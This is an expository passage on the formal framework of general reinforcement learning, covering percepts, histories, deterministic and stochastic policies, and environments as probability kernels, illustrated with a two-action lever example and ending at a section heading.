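# The formal setup of general reinforcement learning: percepts, histories, policies and environments

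## The interaction loop and the probability it uses

General reinforcement learning is a mathematical framework for an agent that acts on its surroundings, gets information back, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent may be a chess program, a robot or a piece of software that operates a phone. Everything outside the agent is called the environment. Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from trial, error and reward, keeps the problem tractable by assuming that the agent sees everything relevant, the environment has a manageable number of states, and the agent can recover from any mistake. The general theory drops these assumptions but keeps the same interaction between agent and environment. Researchers use it to define what it means to act well in an unknown environment and to prove what a learner can and cannot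 achieve there, usually ignoring how much computation this would take.

### One cycle

The agent first sends an action, a symbol a from a fixed set A. The environment then returns a percept, a symbol e from a fixed set E. Each percept is a pair e = (o, r), where o is an observation and r is a reward, which is a number. One action and the percept that follows it make up a cycle, which then repeats. In *AIXIjs*, an online introduction with demonstrations, Aslanides describes this interaction as a turn-based game.

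This setup can describe very different systems. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels and send data packets over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Leike concedes that dividing a robot's operation into discrete steps looks unnatural, since the physical world changes continuously, but notes that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies anyway. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, imagine an agent at a computer terminal connected to the World Wide Web, with keystrokes and mouse movements as actions and the pixels on the monitor as observations. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*,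 train language models to operate cloud phones, which are Android systems hosted on remote servers, through a similar interface in which the models receive screenshots and a written instruction and respond with clicks and drags.

In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* modelled the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes its action on one shared tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on another, which the agent then reads. Since each machine can only read what the other has already written, a percept can depend on the current action and all earlier ones, but not on later ones. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach, so neither has access to the other's inner workings. This setup is symmetric,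 as Hutter notes, and only the reward, which he called "credit", makes one machine the learner. He introduced this asymmetry because humans will eventually be part of the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

### Why the theory starts from a record

The standard model in textbook reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state of the environment, and what happens next depends only on that state and the chosen action. The agent can therefore forget the past. Leike lists typical assumptions of such models: the agent needs no memory to act optimally, there are finitely many states, and the agent can recover from any mistake. These assumptions fail in ordinary life. A shopper in a supermarket cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it, and a robot that drives off a cliff may not recover.

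Calling something "the state" assumes that it contains every fact about the past that matters for the future. A theory meant to hold for all environments cannot assume that someone has already chosen such a state correctly. In any environment, however, the agent has a record of the actions it sent and the percepts it received, so the general theory starts from this record, called the history. This loses no generality, because any rule that uses a summary of the past is also a rule that uses the history. In Leike's terms, the history is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it holds all the information about the past that the agent could use, and in the general case no simpler one exists.

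Dong and colleagues give a small example in which a mistaken summary costs an agent money. The agent runs a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes in the next step with probability 1/2, while fast service takes one step and costs $0.50. Slow service also damages the station's reputation, because the arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. Always serving fast is optimal and earns $0.50 per step. The first baseline agent estimates the arrival rate from data collected under slow service and treats that rate as fixed, and the second tries a small amount of fast service. Neither ever gives up slow service. The second fails because a single long service time among the last twelve is enough to keep the maximum high, so a few fast services barely change the arrival rate.

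Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, noted that if complete histories play the role of states, the theory needs no Markov property, no fixed dynamics over time and no full view of the environment. The drawback is that each state occurs at most once in the agent's life. The agent therefore cannot learn by counting what happened on earlier visits to the same state, and there is no obvious universal measure of similarity for pooling different histories. *Position* (2026), which argues for agents that keep learning after deployment, likewise notes that an agent can never reset to an earlier history. The cloud phones of Beechey and colleagues come close to this condition in practice, because wiping a device completely takes several minutes and cannot remove a social media post.

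*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning seems to need some structure or repeatability, but still proposes to constrain only the interface and leave the environment's dynamics free. Hutter argued that a universal agent may assume only that some exploitable structure exists. Results about learning do need further assumptions, which are stated later as explicit conditions on a set of possible environments. Memory is another concern, because the history grows without limit. In their theory, Dong and colleagues define policies on whole histories, but the agent they build stores only a compact internal state, which it updates after every cycle.

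### The lever example

All the numerical examples use one small environment. The agent faces a lever and has two actions, press (p) and wait (w). The observation is always blank, so we can write each percept as just its reward, which is 0 or 1. Waiting always gives a reward of 0. Pressing gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if the previous action was wait, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, including at the first step.

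| Previous action | Current action | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any, or none | w | 1 | 0 |
| w | p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| p, or none | p | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Pressing every cycle earns 0.1 per cycle on average. Alternating between waiting and pressing earns 0.8 every second cycle, or 0.4 per cycle. The agent can't learn this from the blank observation, and the last reward is of little help because a 0 may follow either action. To predict the next reward, the agent needs its own previous action, which is in the record but not in the percept.

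### Distributions, conditioning and kernels

A probability distribution over a finite set X assigns each element x a number p(x) ≥ 0, and these numbers sum to 1. ΔX denotes the set of all such distributions. In the lever example, the probability of reward 1 determines the whole distribution over percepts.

The conditional probability of an event F given an event G is P(F | G) = P(F and G) / P(G), defined only if P(G) is above 0. Suppose an agent picks each action by a fair coin flip. In any cycle after the first, the probability that it waited in the previous cycle and presses in this one is 1/4, as is the probability that it presses in both. The chance that it presses and gets a reward of 1 is therefore 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.225. Dividing by the 1/2 chance of a press gives P(reward 1 | press) = 0.45. We can also condition on a later event to find the probability of an earlier one. Given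 a reward of 1, the agent waited in the previous cycle with probability 0.2 / 0.225, or 8/9.

The figure 0.45 is correct, but it misleads an agent that explores by coin flips, keeps one average reward per action and then settles on the action with the higher average. The agent finds about 0.45 for pressing and 0 for waiting, so it presses every time, and its reward falls to 0.1 per cycle. Its average for pressing falls too, but stays above the 0 for waiting, so the agent never waits again. The 0.45 depended both on the lever and on how often the coin flips had produced a wait beforehand.

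A probability kernel separates the two. It is a rule κ that assigns to each input x a distribution over outputs, where κ(y | x) is the probability of output y. The general definition also requires the rule to be measurable in the input, a technical condition that lets one average over random inputs. Every rule satisfies this condition when there are finitely or countably many inputs. The table for the lever is a kernel from the last two actions to a percept. In the general theory, an environment is a kernel from the entire history and the current action to a percept. A policy, the agent's rule of behaviour, is a kernel from histories to actions.

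Kernels and conditional probabilities both use the vertical bar, so they are easy to confuse. A kernel assigns no probability to its inputs and is defined for every input, including those that never occur. If an agent never waits, the conditional probability of a reward given a press after a wait is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, but the lever's kernel still gives 0.8. An agent needs such values to work out what would follow from an action it has never tried.

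### Strings and prefixes

Histories are sequences, so the theory describes them using terms for strings. A string over a finite set X of symbols is a finite sequence x₁x₂…xₙ of those symbols. X* is the set of all such strings, including the empty string ε, which has no symbols. A string x is a prefix of a longer sequence if that sequence begins with x.

Suppose some random process produces an endless sequence of symbols, one at a time. One can describe it completely by a function ρ on strings, where ρ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. Two conditions hold. Every sequence begins with the empty string, so ρ(ε) = 1. And whatever begins with x must continue with some symbol, so ρ(x) equals the sum of ρ(xb) over all symbols b. (Environments that may fall silent break the second condition, and need a weaker one.) Note that ρ is not a distribution over X*, because the probabilities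 of the strings of length 1 already add up to 1, and so do those of length 2. The probability of the next symbol is the ratio ρ(b | x) = ρ(xb) / ρ(x), and multiplying these ratios along a string gives back the probability of the whole:

ρ(x₁…xₙ) = ρ(x₁) · ρ(x₂ | x₁) · … · ρ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The same multiplication works for the lever when somebody supplies the actions from outside. Here is a run of four cycles with the actions p, w, p, p.

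| Cycle | Action | Chance of reward 1 | Reward received | Chance of that reward | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | p0 |
| 2 | w | 0 | 0 | 1 | p0 w0 |
| 3 | p | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | p0 w0 p1 |
| 4 | p | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | p0 w0 p1 p0 |

Given these four actions, the lever returns the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 with probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. This figure does not include the probability that an agent chooses those actions, which depends on its policy.

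### Where the framework comes from

The formulation goes back to Hutter's two papers of 2000 and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (most authors date it to 2005, but Hutter's later publicity dates it to 2004). Hutter claimed little originality for the loop. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), a gentler account first issued as a report in 2003, calls this part of the theory the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form. The new step was to have the agent deal with an unknown environment by weighing all computable environments against each other. Hutter named the resulting agent AIXI.

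Several doctoral theses then developed the theory. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) credits Shane Legg's 2008 thesis with laying the philosophical groundwork and studying a formal measure of intelligence built on the framework. Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis added, among other things, an exploration component to AIXI. Leike took the basic definitions from Hutter's book and Lattimore, wrote policy and environment as functions from histories to distributions, and showed that the known optimality claims for AIXI are either trivial or depend on the choice of prior probabilities. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) wrote the current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 500-page book for late undergraduates that they present as both prequel and sequel to the first book.

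Work on continual reinforcement learning, where the best agents never stop learning, uses a nearly identical interface. Dong and colleagues wanted performance guarantees that do not depend on how complex the environment is. Abel, Precup and colleagues wanted an exact definition of the problem in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same set of histories and illustrates it with an agent that chooses which of two coins to toss. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a close resemblance to Hutter's formulation and to McCallum's work from 1995, as does *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), and Abel and colleagues name Hutter, Lattimore and Leike among their models, so this convergence is not independent confirmation. The continual-learning researchers did, however, have different questions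 and found the interface useful for them.

The two lines differ mainly in where they put the reward.

| Source | One cycle | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter, April 2000 | output y, then input x | part of the input, under the name "credit" |
| Leike | action a, then percept e | part of the percept |
| Dong and colleagues | action A, then observation O | the designer's function of history, action and observation |
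| Abel and colleagues | action a, then observation o | a function of action and observation, its location left open |

For most purposes, one can translate between these conventions. If a designer's function computes the reward from the history, the action and the observation, one can pair the reward with the observation to form a percept. Conversely, one can include the reward in the observation and define the function to return it.

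## Percepts, histories and policies

### The reward inside the percept

Each percept pairs an observation with a reward, so the set of percepts E is the product O × R of a set of observations O and a set of rewards R. The lever has one observation and two rewards, and therefore two percepts. Because the reward is part of the percept, it enters the agent's record, and the agent can base later actions on it. The environment produces the percept, including the reward, so an agent that doesn't know its environment doesn't know what earns reward either, and has to learn both from the same record.

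Research on planning often hides the reward from the agent. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) studies teams of agents that act on plans computed in advance from a complete model of the environment. In one of its test problems, two agents stand in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The tiger attacks whoever opens the wrong door, but the agents observe neither the attack nor the penalty. Oliehoek and colleagues hide the rewards because a reward can carry information about the state of the environment, and they want the observations to contain all such information. This works because the planner already has the expected rewards from the model. A learner at the lever has no model, so without the reward it would see only blanks and never discover that pressing the lever brings a reward.

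Splitting the percept is one of several ways to define reward. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) requires only that some reward be defined on the sequence of percepts, and gives the split as an example. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, can learn just as well when R contains only the rewards 0 and 1 as when it is a richer set, but that binary rewards cannot capture the required information in some situations.

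### Why the sets are usually finite

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) assumes that A, O and R are finite and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike makes the same assumptions about actions, percepts and the range of rewards, and gives two reasons for finite sets. First, an agent with finite sets sends and receives only a finite amount of information in each cycle, as any real machine does. Second, finite sets help to guarantee that a best policy exists, because there are only finitely many distinct deterministic policies over the first t cycles. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, if action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, action n + 1 always gives a higher reward.

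Finite sets can be enormous. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes 240,000 bits, so there are 2^240,000 possible observations. The theory's definitions apply equally to this set and the lever's two percepts. Aslanides requires only that the sets be countable, allows any integer rewards, and notes that many, but not all, of the important results carry over to continuous sets. Oliehoek and colleagues knew of no research on infinite sets for teams of agents with limited sight.

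The set A also stays the same in every cycle. In chess, where the legal moves depend on the position, the environment can ignore or penalise an illegal move. Catt develops a method that, with a language model's help, recodes different action sets, such as chess moves and the controls of a car, into a single small set while preserving the usual interaction between agent and environment.

### Who moves first

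Hutter, Leike, and Kim and Lee let the agent move first, so a history has the form a₁e₁a₂e₂… and the agent chooses its first action before seeing anything. Other authors start with the environment. Beechey and colleagues write a history as o₀a₀o₁a₁…oₜ, which suits a phone that shows a screen before anyone touches it. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, each step consists of a state, an action and a reward, in that order.

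Adding a dummy action with no effect at the start turns an environment-first problem into an agent-first one. The next percept is then the first observation with a reward of 0. In the survey's order S₁A₁R₁S₂A₂R₂…, the percept after the dummy action is (S₁, 0), and the percept after A₁ is (S₂, R₁). The extra cycle shifts all time indices by one.

In the other direction, one puts an empty observation before the agent's first action, as Oliehoek and colleagues do. Their agents formally observe something first but learn nothing from it.

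### The set of histories

A history of t cycles is an element of (A × E)ᵗ, and the set of all histories, (A × E)*, is the union of these sets for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the lever, there is one empty history, four histories of one cycle (p0, p1, w0 and w1), and 4ᵗ histories of t cycles. The set of histories depends only on A and E, not on the environment, so it includes w1 even though waiting never produces a reward.

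Each history is finite, but there are infinitely many histories. Kim and Lee treat infinite sequences separately, as the possible outcomes of a whole interaction. Every history is the beginning of some outcome. They write h with the subscript "<t" for what the agent knows when it chooses its t-th action. This is hₜ₋₁ in the notation used for the lever.

A history belongs to one agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the framework to several agents and gives each a personal history of its actions and percepts. Each agent's personal environment includes the other agents.

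### Why the agent records its own actions

An agent that doesn't store its own actions can lose information it needs to predict rewards. With the lever, the next reward depends on the previous action. Suppose an agent chose its first action by a fair coin flip, received a reward of 0 and kept only the percept. The probability that it waited is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or 10/19. From its point of view, a press now succeeds with probability 10/19 × 0.8 + 9/19 × 0.1, or about 0.47. If it had also stored the action, it would know whether that probability was 0.8 (after waiting) or 0.1 (after pressing), and the past rewards would add no information.

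For the lever, the last action is a sufficient statistic, but no summary that merges histories is sufficient in every environment. Take any two different histories h and h′ over the lever's actions and percepts. Construct an environment in which, after h, a press earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a wait does so with probability 0.1, while after h′ the probabilities are swapped. After every other history, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both h and h′ can occur. An agent that summarises h and h′ in the same way must press with the same probability q after both. Its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8q after h and 0.9 − 0.8q after h′, which average to 0.5 whatever q is. An agent that uses the full history can get an expected reward of 0.9 after both. Any summary that merges two histories therefore lowers the expected reward an agent can get in some environment, and in this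 sense only the full history is sufficient in general. For a restricted class of environments, a shorter summary, or state, may be enough.

Real agents have to summarise their histories. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) requires that any continual learner be able to operate with finite memory. For the language models of Beechey and colleagues, a fixed function cuts or summarises the history to produce a prompt of limited length. Such an agent still has a policy on full histories, but that policy gives the same distribution over actions after any two histories that produce the same prompt.

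### Deterministic and stochastic policies

After a history h, a policy π gives the distribution π(· | h) over the next action. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one action after every history, and that action can be written π(h). The policy that alternates at the lever is deterministic because it always waits after histories of even length, including the empty one, and always presses after histories of odd length. A stochastic policy gives positive probability to more than one action after at least one history. The agent that flips a fair coin in every cycle has π(p | h) = π(w | h) = 1/2 for every h.

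One can also ask how a policy responds to a whole sequence of percepts. Kim and Lee write

π(a₁…aₜ ‖ e₁…eₜ₋₁) = π(a₁ | h₀) · π(a₂ | h₁) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁)

for the probability that the agent sends these actions when somebody feeds it these percepts. The double bar marks the percepts as inputs, which have no probability of their own here. For the coin-flipping agent, the product is 1/2ᵗ whatever the actions and percepts are. Two policies behave identically in every environment exactly when they agree on all these products.

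### A learning algorithm is one fixed policy

In the general theory, an agent's policy stays the same as it learns and only the history changes, although people often say that the agent changes its policy. For example, suppose the agent that explores the lever by coin flips does so for 100 cycles and then settles on the action with the higher average reward. Its policy is a single rule that can be written down before the first cycle: π(p | h) = 1/2 if h has fewer than 100 cycles, and otherwise π puts probability 1 on the action with the higher average reward in h.

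Kim and Lee do the same with a much more ambitious learner called AIQI. It predicts the discounted sum of future rewards for each action, using a weighted mixture of many candidate predictors. Candidates that predicted the earlier returns well gain weight. With probability 1 − τ the agent takes the action with the highest predicted sum, and with probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random. If a*(h) is the action with the highest prediction after history h, and |A| is the number of actions, the policy is

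π(a | h) = (1 − τ) · [1 if a = a*(h), otherwise 0] + τ / |A|

With two actions and τ = 0.1, the favoured action has probability 0.95 and the other 0.05. All the learning happens inside a*(h).

Other authors use "policy" for only part of the agent. In *Position*, a policy maps the agent's compressed state to a distribution over actions, and a separate learning rule maps each history to a distribution over policies. Drawing a policy from that distribution and applying it to the compressed state gives a single kernel from histories to actions, which is a policy in the general sense.

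This formulation applies one standard to learning and acting, because a policy's expected reward accounts for whatever the agent gives up while it learns. It also exposes a difficulty, because the rewards that AIQI tries to predict depend on its own later actions, which in turn depend on its predictors. Kim and Lee therefore have to assume that the candidates include one that predicts correctly for an agent using this same mixture. They call this the grain of truth condition, and their solution requires an agent that can break ties at random.

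### Counting deterministic policies

An agent that faces the lever for two cycles makes its first choice after the empty history and its second after one of p0, p1, w0 and w1. A deterministic policy for two cycles assigns one of two actions to each of these five histories, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such policies, many of which behave identically.

| History | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| empty | w | w |
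| p0 | p | w |
| p1 | p | w |
| w0 | p | p |
| w1 | p | p |

Both policies wait and then press. They differ only after the histories p0 and p1, which neither reaches because both begin by waiting. The first action and the second action after each of the two possible percepts determine a policy's behaviour, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Each behaviour corresponds to four functions, since the actions after the two unreachable histories are arbitrary. At the lever, only six behaviours differ, because a reward of 1 never follows a wait, so a policy that waits first never uses its action for that case.

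In the general count given by Oliehoek and colleagues, an agent with |A| actions and |E| percepts may have to choose at any of 1 + |A||E| + … + (|A||E|)ᵐ⁻¹ histories during m cycles, so the number of functions is |A| raised to this sum. The number of behaviours is |A| raised to a smaller sum, 1 + |E| + … + |E|ᵐ⁻¹, which counts only percept sequences. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) derives the number of behaviours by drawing each policy as a tree, with an action at every node and a branch for every observation. For three cycles at the lever, there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 functions but only 2⁷ = 128 behaviours. Both counts grow doubly exponentially with the number of cycles.

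A deterministic agent therefore needs no record of its actions, because it can work them out from its policy and percepts. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives such a policy for a version of the tiger problem, as a table of seven observation sequences. The agent takes the same action for two steps and switches at the third only if both observations point to the same side. A stochastic agent can't reconstruct its actions this way, as the coin flip at the lever showed. The entries for unreachable histories also matter when somebody else has been in control. If a person presses the lever in the first cycle and then hands over to the agent, the agent acts differently under policies A and B.

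### Randomising at every step or once at the start

An agent can randomise by making a fresh random choice in every cycle, or by drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it from then on. Game theorists call the first a behaviour strategy and the second a mixed strategy. Kuhn proved in 1953 that for players with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls two strategies equivalent if they give the same probability to each way the game can end. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) explains perfect recall as meaning that a player who has to move knows at least what she knew and did at her earlier moves. An agent with a full history meets this condition because hₜ contains hₜ₋₁ and the action aₜ.

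An agent that makes a fresh random choice in each cycle can instead make a single draw before the first cycle. For every history h, it independently draws an action from π(· | h) and records it in a table, which is a deterministic policy. Each history occurs at most once, so the agent uses each entry at most once, and drawing it in advance or on the spot makes no difference. For the coin-flipping agent and two cycles, each of the 32 functions has probability 1/32, and each of the 8 behaviours has probability 1/8. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) describes the reverse practice as randomising "lazily", with the agent settling each part of the draw just before it affects an action.

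Going from a draw to fresh choices takes a calculation. Suppose the agent draws deterministic policy d with probability w(d). Call d consistent with a history if d would have chosen every action in it, given what came before. Let W(h) be the total probability of the policies consistent with h, and W(ha) the total probability of those that also choose a after h. The equivalent policy is

π(a | h) = W(ha) / W(h)

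This is the conditional probability that the drawn policy chooses a, given the actions so far. A percept rules out no policy, so W(hₜ) = W(hₜ₋₁aₜ). When we multiply the ratios along a history, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the total probability of the deterministic policies that choose exactly these actions in response to these percepts, as required. If W(h) = 0, the agent never reaches h, and any value for π(a | h) will do.

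Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, uses the same kind of updating. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it, the agent keeps a mixture of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well. It uses this mixture to predict its own actions, whereas Kuhn's construction uses a mixture to choose actions.

Now suppose an agent at the lever flips one fair coin at the start to decide between "always press" and "always wait". After the empty history, both policies are still possible, so π(p | h₀) = 1/2. After one or more presses and no waits, only "always press" is consistent with the history, so π(p | h) = 1. Likewise, after one or more waits and no presses, π(w | h) = 1. The equivalent policy randomises its first action and then repeats it, unlike a policy that flips a new coin in every cycle.

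| Actions in cycles 1 and 2 | One flip at the start | A new flip in every cycle |
|---|---|---|
| p, p | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| p, w | 0 | 1/4 |
| w, p | 0 | 1/4 |
| w, w | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both agents press with probability 1/2 in any single cycle, but their average rewards differ. The agent that flips only once receives 0.05 per cycle on average, half of the 0.1 for constant pressing. The agent that flips again each cycle averages 0.225 from the second cycle on, because some of its presses follow a wait.

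The copying policy needs to know its first action. Suppose the agent remembers only which cycle it is in, and presses with probability q₁ in the first cycle and q₂ in the second. To match the single flip, it must never press and then wait, so q₁(1 − q₂) = 0. Then either q₁ = 0 and it never presses twice, or q₂ = 1 and it never waits twice, so it cannot produce the probabilities 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2. *Game Theory* uses the same four numbers in a one-player game to show that Kuhn's theorem fails without perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves more generally that fresh choices can match every mixed strategy only if the player has perfect recall. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends Kuhn's theorem to players who are unaware of parts of the game.

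The equivalence also covers agents whose random choices are not all recorded in the history. Thompson sampling, as Aslanides describes it, draws a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The agent's actions therefore depend on a draw that is not part of the history. Averaging over the draws that fit the actions so far gives a kernel from histories to actions that produces the same histories with the same probabilities, as long as the draw affects the environment only through the agent's actions.

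Stochastic policies are unnecessary when the environment is known. Following one amounts to drawing a deterministic policy at random, so its expected reward is an average over deterministic policies, and some deterministic policy does at least as well as that average. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that even a team of agents has an optimal deterministic plan for a finite number of steps.

Randomness can help an agent that has to learn. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter about how close a policy can get, and stay, to the best possible value in every environment of a broad class. On a scale from 0 to 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a final gap smaller than 1/4. Catt describes a stochastic agent called Inq whose gap shrinks to zero.

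This does not contradict Kuhn's theorem, because the criterion concerns the expected future reward at each moment and not just the resulting histories. A deterministic policy that keeps exploring does so at definite moments, and its expected reward can drop at each of them. A stochastic policy can make exploration unlikely at any given moment but certain to happen again eventually, which keeps the expected loss small at every moment. This is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random. Each policy that could be drawn still has drops, but they come at different times, so averaging over the policies consistent with the history smooths them out.

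## Environments as probability kernels

For each history h and action a, the kernel of an environment ν gives a distribution ν(· | h, a) over the next percept. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one the agent faces, and ν for any environment.

Researchers also define environments in three other ways. Some start from the probability of a whole percept sequence given a whole action sequence. Others give a separate distribution for each number of cycles. Hutter began with deterministic machines and added randomness by drawing the machine from a distribution. The definitions agree on everything that can happen in a run, but differ in what they leave unspecified.

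### From single cycles to whole sequences

Suppose somebody fixes the first t actions in advance and feeds them to the environment one by one. The probability that it returns the percepts e₁…eₜ is the product of the kernel's values along the way:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | h₀, a₁) · ν(e₂ | h₁, a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The left side is the contextual form of the environment. As with policies, the double bar marks the inputs, which here are the actions. In the lever's earlier four-cycle run, for example, the actions were p, w, p, p, and ν(0010 ‖ pwpp) = 0.648. For two cycles, the lever's contextual form fits in a small table.

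| Actions | Rewards 0, 0 | Rewards 0, 1 | Rewards 1, 0 | Rewards 1, 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, p | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| p, w | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| w, p | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w, w | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Division leads back to the kernel. The product for t cycles has one more factor than the product for t − 1 cycles, so the ratio of the two is that last factor:

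ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) / ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁)

For example, a first press earns 0 with probability 0.9, and two presses earn 0 and then 1 with probability 0.09. The chance that the second press succeeds after p0 is therefore 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1, which matches the lever's definition. After w0, it is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8.

The kernel suits simulating an environment, since a simulation proceeds cycle by cycle. The contextual form is more convenient for judging how well an environment fits a whole record, because it gives a single number.

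### Percepts cannot depend on later actions

The kernel's only inputs are the history and the current action, so a percept can't depend on later actions. A definition that starts from whole sequences has to add this as a requirement, called the chronological condition. In Leike's version, if two infinite action sequences agree in the first t actions, the environment must give the same probability to any percepts e₁…eₜ under both. This is why only a₁…aₜ needs to appear after the double bar.

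Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, build the condition into their definition. For them, an environment is a sequence of functions ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, where ρₙ takes n actions and gives a distribution over sequences of n percepts. The first function, ρ₀, gives probability 1 to the empty sequence. The functions must also satisfy a consistency equation for every n, all actions and all earlier percepts:

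ρₙ₋₁(e₁…eₙ₋₁ | a₁…aₙ₋₁) = sum over eₙ of ρₙ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ)

The action aₙ appears only on the right, so the sum must be the same for every aₙ. In the lever example, the probability that the first press earns 0 is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9 in the row p, p and 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 in the row p, w. Hutter requires only that the sum not depend on the last action, and then drops that action from the notation.

Every kernel satisfies the consistency equation, because when we sum the product for n cycles over the last percept, the last factor sums to 1, which leaves the product for n − 1 cycles. Conversely, if the equation holds, the ratios form a distribution, because the numerators for all possible eₙ add up to the denominator. The definition of Veness and colleagues is therefore the contextual form for a finite number of cycles, written with a single bar.

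The equation also extends easily to several agents. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) replaces each action with a list of all agents' actions and each percept with a list of all agents' percepts, and keeps the equation as it is. The equation then means that no agent's action can affect any agent's earlier percepts.

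A device whose first percept equals the agent's second action fails the condition. If we count a press as 1 and a wait as 0, the first reward is 1 if the agent presses in the second cycle and 0 if it waits. Suppose the second reward is always 0. Each sequence of two actions still has a distribution over rewards, since p, p and w, p give 1, 0 with certainty, while p, w and w, w give 0, 0. But the probability that a first press earns 1 is 1 in the row p, p and 0 in the row p, w, so no function ρ₁ satisfies the equation, and the device isn't an environment.

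An agent could not interact with this device either. The device would have to give the first reward before the agent chooses its second action, which may depend on that reward. If the agent waits after a reward of 1 and presses after a reward of 0, no first reward is possible.

The first reward can match the second action perfectly without violating the condition. Suppose the environment sets the first reward by a fair coin flip, and the agent presses after a 1 and waits after a 0. The two always match, but only because the agent copies the environment. If somebody else supplies the actions, the first reward is still 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the second action will be, so the condition holds. It also holds for an environment that predicts the agent's next action from the history and bases the reward on that prediction, even if the prediction is always right.

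### Histories that the environment rules out

The ratio is undefined when its denominator is 0. In the lever example, waiting never earns a reward, so ν(1 ‖ w) = 0, and the ratio for the chance that a press succeeds after the history w1 is 0 / 0. Veness et al. and Ng et al. therefore define the ratio only where the earlier term is positive. The lever's kernel still gives this press a 0.8 chance of success, because the previous action was a wait.

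The kernel thus specifies more than the contextual form. Consider a second lever that works like the first, except that once waiting has earned a reward, waiting always earns 1 and pressing always earns 0. Waiting never earns a first reward, so the exception never applies and no experiment could tell the two levers apart. Their kernels differ, but they have the same contextual form because any product that includes one of the new values also includes a factor of 0.

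The difference matters for some definitions. Leike calls a policy optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history, including those that cannot occur. After w1, with one cycle to go, the best action is to press at the first lever and to wait at the second. A policy can therefore be optimal for one lever and not for the other, even though it earns the same from both. The agent never loses anything by this in practice because, as Leike notes, a policy with the highest possible value at the start also acts optimally after every history it can reach.

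AIXI considers all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by printing lower bounds that rise towards the true value. Leike points out that it matters whether this requirement applies to the kernel or to the contextual form. If a program can approximate the kernel in this way, it can multiply the bounds to get lower bounds for the whole product, which is the contextual form. The reverse fails because the kernel is a ratio of two such products, and dividing by a lower bound on the denominator can make the estimate too high. AIXI's class uses the weaker requirement, on the contextual form.

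This complication arises only for environments whose probabilities can sum to less than 1. If they sum to 1, a program can also find an upper bound on the probability of a percept sequence by subtracting its lower bounds for all other sequences of the same length from 1. With both bounds, it can approximate the ratio as closely as desired wherever the ratio exists.

### Why the contextual form is not a joint distribution

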